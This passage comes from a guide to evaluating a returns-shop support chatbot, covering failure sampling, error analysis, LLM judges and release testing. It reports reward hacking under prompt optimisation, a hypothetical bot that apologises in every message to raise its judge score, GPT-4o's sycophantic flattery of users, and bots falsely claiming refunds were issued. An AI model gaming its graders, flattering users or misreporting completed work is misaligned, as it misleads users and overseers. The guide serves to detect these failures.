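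Complaints are easy to collect but miss many failures. At the 2% rating rate that Nam and colleagues found, the shop would hear about two of its 100 failures. Angry customers may respond more often, but they won't report failures they don't notice, which *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls "invisible". The bare wire could easily be one of these.

Simple filters can search every conversation for warning signs without calling a language model. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested filters that look for customers who rephrase a request or ask for a person, and for bots that repeat themselves or make failed tool calls. Three experts, who didn't know how each conversation had been chosen, found 82% of the filtered conversations useful for improving the bot, compared with 74% of long conversations and 54% of random ones. Each method was tested on only 100 conversations,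 so the filters' lead over picking long ones could be due to chance. More than a third of the random conversations were failures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filters find rare failures.

One failure that matters to the returns shop is the bot saying it has completed a task, such as a refund, when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested a filter for this failure. A simple classifier based on word counts found 72% of cases by flagging 10% of conversations. The best judge found 13% by flagging the same share, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The published figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test conversations were failures, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about 21% of failures by flagging 10% of its set.

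It is fairer to compare how often each grader rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. The classifier did so about 83% of the time and the judges at most 64%, while guessing would give 50%. The classifier was still better, but it needed labelled examples from the same kind of business. At the error rates in Advani's test, it would flag about 54,000 of the shop's million replies to catch 72 of the 100 failures. For false claims about refunds, the shop should compare the bot's message with its records. Advani also recommends such direct checks when the stakes are high.

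These methods find different failures, so a company can divide its reviewing time among them. The food-delivery company that Jiang and colleagues describe sets aside some reviews for the most suspicious conversations, some for borderline ones, and some for low-scoring or unusual ones that might reveal a new kind of failure. A complaint or a request to talk to a person can make a conversation more suspicious, but the company needs other evidence to put it in the first group. The company counts only confirmed failures, so its published failure rate is a minimum.

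*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team in which people review about 300 items a week, drawn from those the judge passed, sent for revision or rejected. If the returns shop could review as many, it might choose 150 of the judge's strongest flags, 50 borderline cases, 50 complaints and 50 random conversations. If the random conversations keep including failures that the judge passed, the shop should spend more of its review time on random conversations and revise the rubric.

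## Which method to use at each stage of development

A shop with a live bot may need programs, people and language models to grade it, but the shop can start with much less. The methods it needs at each stage depend on what it has to decide next: what to fix, whether a change broke anything, which version to keep, or whether to release the bot to customers.

### The first prototype

A team with a new prototype has to decide what to fix first, and the cheapest way to find out is to read conversations. *AI Evals*, the guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, calls this error analysis and adapts it from qualitative research:

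1. Collect about 100 varied conversations. A team without customers can invent the messages.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 and note in their own words what went wrong. Noting only the first fault in each conversation is usually enough, because later faults often follow from it.
3. Group similar notes, name each group and count the conversations in it.
4. Let a language model search the remaining conversations for more examples. The same person accepts or rejects each suggestion.
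5. Stop when new conversations no longer reveal new kinds of fault or change the existing groups.

Thirty conversations will reliably reveal only the common faults. A fault that occurs in 10% of conversations has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 30, but a fault that occurs in 3% has only a 60% chance. With 100 conversations, the chance of seeing the rarer fault rises to 95%. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends reviewing 50 to 100 early outputs.

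Suppose a supervisor reads 100 test conversations with the returns bot and finds a fault in 41:

| Fault | Conversations | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the deadline from the order date | 15 | Has its software calculate the date, and adds a program check |
| Asks again for the order number | 9 | Stores the number and shows it to the bot on every turn |
| Ignores a complaint about the service | 8 | Tells the bot to acknowledge complaints |
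| Provides no return label | 6 | Builds the missing feature |
| Refunds the wrong card | 3 | Fixes the refund tool, and adds a program check |

Only the ignored complaints might eventually need a judge, and the shop should first check whether the new instruction fixes them. The missing label belongs on the list even though the model didn't cause it, because the customer still can't return the lamp.

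It is too early to use a judge here because the shop doesn't yet know what the judge should check for. If the rubric asked about "helpfulness", the judge could pass all six conversations that lacked a return label. Writing a detailed rubric in advance doesn't solve this, because people change their idea of a good reply as they read conversations, which *AI Evals* calls criteria drift. In the guide's example, a support bot hands refund requests to a person, as the policy requires, and reviewers realise how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations.

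Judges also need labelled examples. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 for each judge, so judges for all five faults would take 500 to 1,000, mostly for faults that the shop can simply fix. The shop should consider a judge when a fault keeps coming back after it has changed the instructions, no program can detect the fault, and supervisors can't keep up with the reading.

### Each code change

Once the bot works reasonably well, a fixed set of program checks is usually enough to find out whether each change has broken something. *AI Evals* suggests 100 or more test cases that cover the main features, past bugs and known edge cases. Anthropic expects a bot to pass nearly all of these regression tests, and keeps a separate set of harder tasks to guide improvement. Once the bot reliably passes a harder task, that task can move into the regression set. The first tasks can come from the error analysis,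 and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 enough at the start, because early changes tend to have large effects.

Many of these tests don't need a simulated customer. The team can take a real conversation, cut it off before one of the bot's replies, and have the new version write that reply. If the bot gave a wrong deadline on the fourth turn, for example, *AI Evals* suggests first asking the same question in a single message. If the bot still gets it wrong, the earlier turns weren't the cause, so a one-message test is enough. But neither test shows how the customer would have responded to the new reply.

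The shop can add a judge for a criterion once it has validated the judge on that criterion. *AI Evals* advises using 10% to 20% of the labels as examples in the judge's prompt, 40% to 45% to improve the prompt, and the rest for one final test. With 200 labels, the final test might contain 85 replies, 40 of them failures. If the judge catches 36 of the 40, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%.

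Even a good judge shouldn't block changes automatically, because one that wrongly fails 2% of good replies could block most changes tested on 100 of them. The shop can instead run the judge overnight and have someone read the new failures.

How often to run a test depends on its cost, whether it still finds failures and how much a failure would matter. *AI Evals* recommends running a cheap program check on every change, even if the bot always passes. If an expensive judge passes everything, *AI Evals* recommends running it every two weeks or dropping it, unless the failure would be very serious. For example, if a legal assistant might disclose confidential information, it recommends running the judge before every release.

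The guide also recommends reading 10 to 20 conversations a week, and at least 100 new ones after a major change. If people keep finding faults while the bot passes every test, the team needs to repeat the error analysis.

### Choosing between two prompts or models

Program checks may settle this choice too. If the chatbot sends more refunds to the wrong card with a new prompt, the shop should reject that prompt, however tactful the replies are. If the two versions do equally well on the checks, the shop can have a language model judge compare each pair of replies in both orders, and have supervisors grade a random sample of the same pairs.

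Suppose the judge compares replies to 400 messages, and the new prompt wins 59% of them, with split verdicts counted as half a win. Supervisors compare 100 of the same pairs without knowing which version wrote which reply. They prefer the new prompt in 52% of those pairs, compared with 60% for the judge. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 59% gives a corrected win rate of 51%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too close to 50% to show that the new prompt is better.

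If the choice matters, the shop needs more human verdicts or a trial with customers. Otherwise it can pick whichever version is cheaper.

*AI Evals* says developers can usually use the same model for the bot and the judge. That is reasonable when the judge answers a narrow pass-or-fail question and has matched human labels on it. It is riskier when comparing two companies' models, because the judge's preference for its own model's answers could decide the result.

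### When the score becomes the target

A team can also have software rewrite the bot's prompt until the judge gives it higher scores, but the bot may learn to satisfy the judge without getting better. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this on three tasks with flawed scores. In one, a model had to link two words through common phrases and then list every possible weakness in its answer. The judge read the whole reply, including that list, when deciding whether the links were valid, so the model could score better by not admitting any weaknesses.

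Tuning generally raised the flawed scores and lowered the true quality. The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and, in these runs, told the tuning software to look for them, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The tuned prompts often described in plain language how to exploit the loophole, and removing those passages improved the true quality. A team that tunes a prompt this way should read the tuned prompt before using it.

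The returns bot could learn a similar trick. If the judge is scoring whether a reply acknowledges the customer's complaint, tuning might produce a bot that apologises in every message. Its score could rise from 80% to 98% while customers find it more irritating. The old calibration labels wouldn't reveal this because they cover replies from before the tuning, so supervisors have to grade new replies from the tuned bot. The same applies when a judge's score is used as a reward in training.

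### Release and the GPT-4o update

Before release, people who know the policy should spend time talking to the bot, and then a small share of customers should try it. These methods can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they help only if the company acts on the results. OpenAI had results from both methods before it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

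OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had:

| Evidence | What it showed | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no release test measured sycophancy | Counted in favour of release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Decided the matter |
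| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

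The expert warning may have been more specific than this account suggests. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. They also report that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic.

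Error analysis can start from a tester's remark that something feels off. OpenAI could have asked the testers to mark the replies that bothered them, then sorted those replies by kind and counted how many there were of each.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Early measurements on real traffic are more informative, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward. In those measurements, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The card reports that the grader used for factual errors agreed with people on 75% of claims, but its section on sycophancy reports no such check.

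*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further step that OpenAI added that year. An unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations, and OpenAI estimates how often each fault occurs. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary by the researchers, this method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 54%. The method is harder to apply to bots that use tools. To replay a refund conversation, for example, the returns shop would have to restore its order records to their state at the time.

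### Whether a judge would have caught the flattery

Several later studies used judges to detect sycophancy and compared the judges' verdicts with people's. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) and *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined whether a model sides with the user. *SyPS* (2026) covered open-ended advice, and *PersistBench* (2026) tested models that remember earlier conversations.

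| Study | Human-labelled sample | Cohen's kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *PersistBench* | 50 | 0.54 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | 300 | 0.63 |
| *SyPS* | 500, less the unclear cases | 0.73 |
| *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* | 140 | Above 0.75 |

The last three used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as the judge, all of which OpenAI already had when it released the update.

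Even the weakest of these judges might have been good enough to detect a large change. The published rates for *PersistBench* imply that its judge caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. Suppose an update raises the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 15%. That judge would flag about 29% of the old version's replies and 34% of the new one's. With 2,000 replies from each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests. With 200 from each, the shop or company could easily miss the change. The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions, which may not hold if the new version flatters more subtly.

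So a judge with a sycophancy rubric would probably have caught the change if the test included realistic multi-turn conversations. A judge that only picked the better reply might not have, because it could have favored flattering replies as much as the users did. Comparing the update with the previous version would also have understated the problem, since that version was already sycophantic.

It is less clear that a bad score would have stopped the release. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, blames missing tests. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account, but a measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss than the experts' impressions.

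A smaller version of this problem arises when the returns bot replies to angry customers. *SyPS* reports difficulty separating proper emotional support from sycophancy, and counts empathy as sycophancy only if the reply also endorses the user's view or conclusion. Under that rule, "I'm sorry you had to write three times" is fine, but "You're right, we owe you a refund" fails if the policy doesn't allow a refund.

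### Where the published advice differs

Anthropic, OpenAI and *AI Evals* all recommend tests designed for the particular product and judges checked against people. They disagree on several practical questions:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | *AI Evals* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should people grade? | As little as possible, according to its developer documentation | Experts should regularly audit judges and read logs | At least 30 conversations by hand at first, then 100 to 200 labels per judge |
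| Should tests come before features? | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Are ready-made metrics useful? | Recommends task-specific tests | Warns against generic metrics, but uses two in an example | Only for finding conversations to read |
| Pass or fail, or a scale? | Either, with partial credit for complex tasks | Pass or fail or pairwise for judges; scales with a pass mark for people | Pass or fail |

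In its documentation, Anthropic favors many automatically graded questions over fewer graded by hand. In its guide to testing agents, the company puts more weight on human review and says it doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the conversations. Husain and Shankar go further, reporting that they spend 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects.

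More test cases reduce random error, so Anthropic's preference makes sense for program checks and for judges whose errors the team has measured. Extra cases don't help find a fault that nobody has thought to test for. The returns shop can run thousands of refund checks, but a supervisor should read 100 conversations first.

Whether to write tests before building the bot depends on the criterion. The shop can write its refund and deadline checks first because its policy defines the right result. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing tests first, but makes an exception for requirements known in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. The shop can't yet write a good test for tact because it doesn't know how the bot will offend people.

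OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, an older developer guide, is inconsistent about ready-made metrics. It lists relying on overly generic metrics as a mistake, yet its example for summaries sets targets of 0.40 on ROUGE-L and 80% on coherence. The returns shop couldn't use either target to check whether a customer got the right deadline. *AI Evals* is more convincing here, since a low coherence score can at least be a reason to read a conversation.

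The case against scales is weaker. *AI Evals* argues that graders disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and that a scale needs a larger sample than pass or fail grading to detect a difference. The second claim is true only if graders use the scale inconsistently. If graders are consistent and scores follow a bell curve, converting the scores to pass or fail at the midpoint loses about 36% of the information, so the shop would need about 57% more replies to detect a small change.

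The evidence from *PersistBench* is mixed. The judge matched people's exact scores on 54% of replies and their pass-or-fail verdicts on 78%. However, kappa was higher for the scores (0.73) than for pass or fail (0.54), though the two values aren't directly comparable because the version of kappa used for the scores gives credit for near misses.

Pass or fail still suits the returns bot, because the shop uses each verdict to decide whether someone should fix the reply. The shop can give partial credit by counting separate checks. A bot that identifies the order and gives the right deadline but fails to issue the refund would pass two of the three checks.

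### Graders for the six criteria

The returns shop could assign its graders like this:

| Criterion | First prototype | Each code change | Choice between versions | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Refund matches policy | Program | Program | Program | Program, plus supervisors on a sample of trial refunds |
| Correct deadline | Supervisor | Program | Program, with a judge for dates it can't convert | Program, plus supervisors on a sample |
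| Policy supports the claims | Supervisor | Validated judge, overnight | Judge, plus supervisors on a sample from both versions | Supervisors try difficult questions |
| Tact | Supervisor | Validated judge, overnight | Judge in both orders, plus supervisors on a sample of pairs | Supervisors, and customers in a limited trial |
| Remembers earlier turns and hands over when needed | Supervisor | Program for handovers with a known answer; validated judge for memory | The same, plus supervisors on a sample from both versions | Supervisors read whole conversations |

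Supervisors grade a smaller sample themselves until the language model judge has passed a test comparing its grades with theirs. After release, developers also use random samples, complaints and filters.

### Retiring a judge

Some judges are only temporary. The shop might use one for deadlines until its software starts filling in the date. It can then replace the judge in four steps:

1. **Write the program check and run it alongside the judge.** Use the calibration set and a few hundred recent conversations.
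2. **Have supervisors settle every disagreement.** Suppose the two graders disagree on 14 of 500 conversations, and the supervisors side with the program on 12. They should also read a sample of the conversations on which both agreed.
3. **Look at the program's mistakes.** If the other two replies contain dates in a form the program misread, fix the rule and test it on new conversations. If the program can't interpret some dates at all, keep the judge for those.
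4. **Switch off the judge, but keep its prompt and the human labels.** A new returns policy could bring back wording that the program can't check.

*AI Evals* also suggests retiring a judge, or running it less often, when every test case passes. Before doing that, the shop should test the judge on a few replies with known faults. If the judge passes those too, it is missing faults, and the bot may be no better than before.
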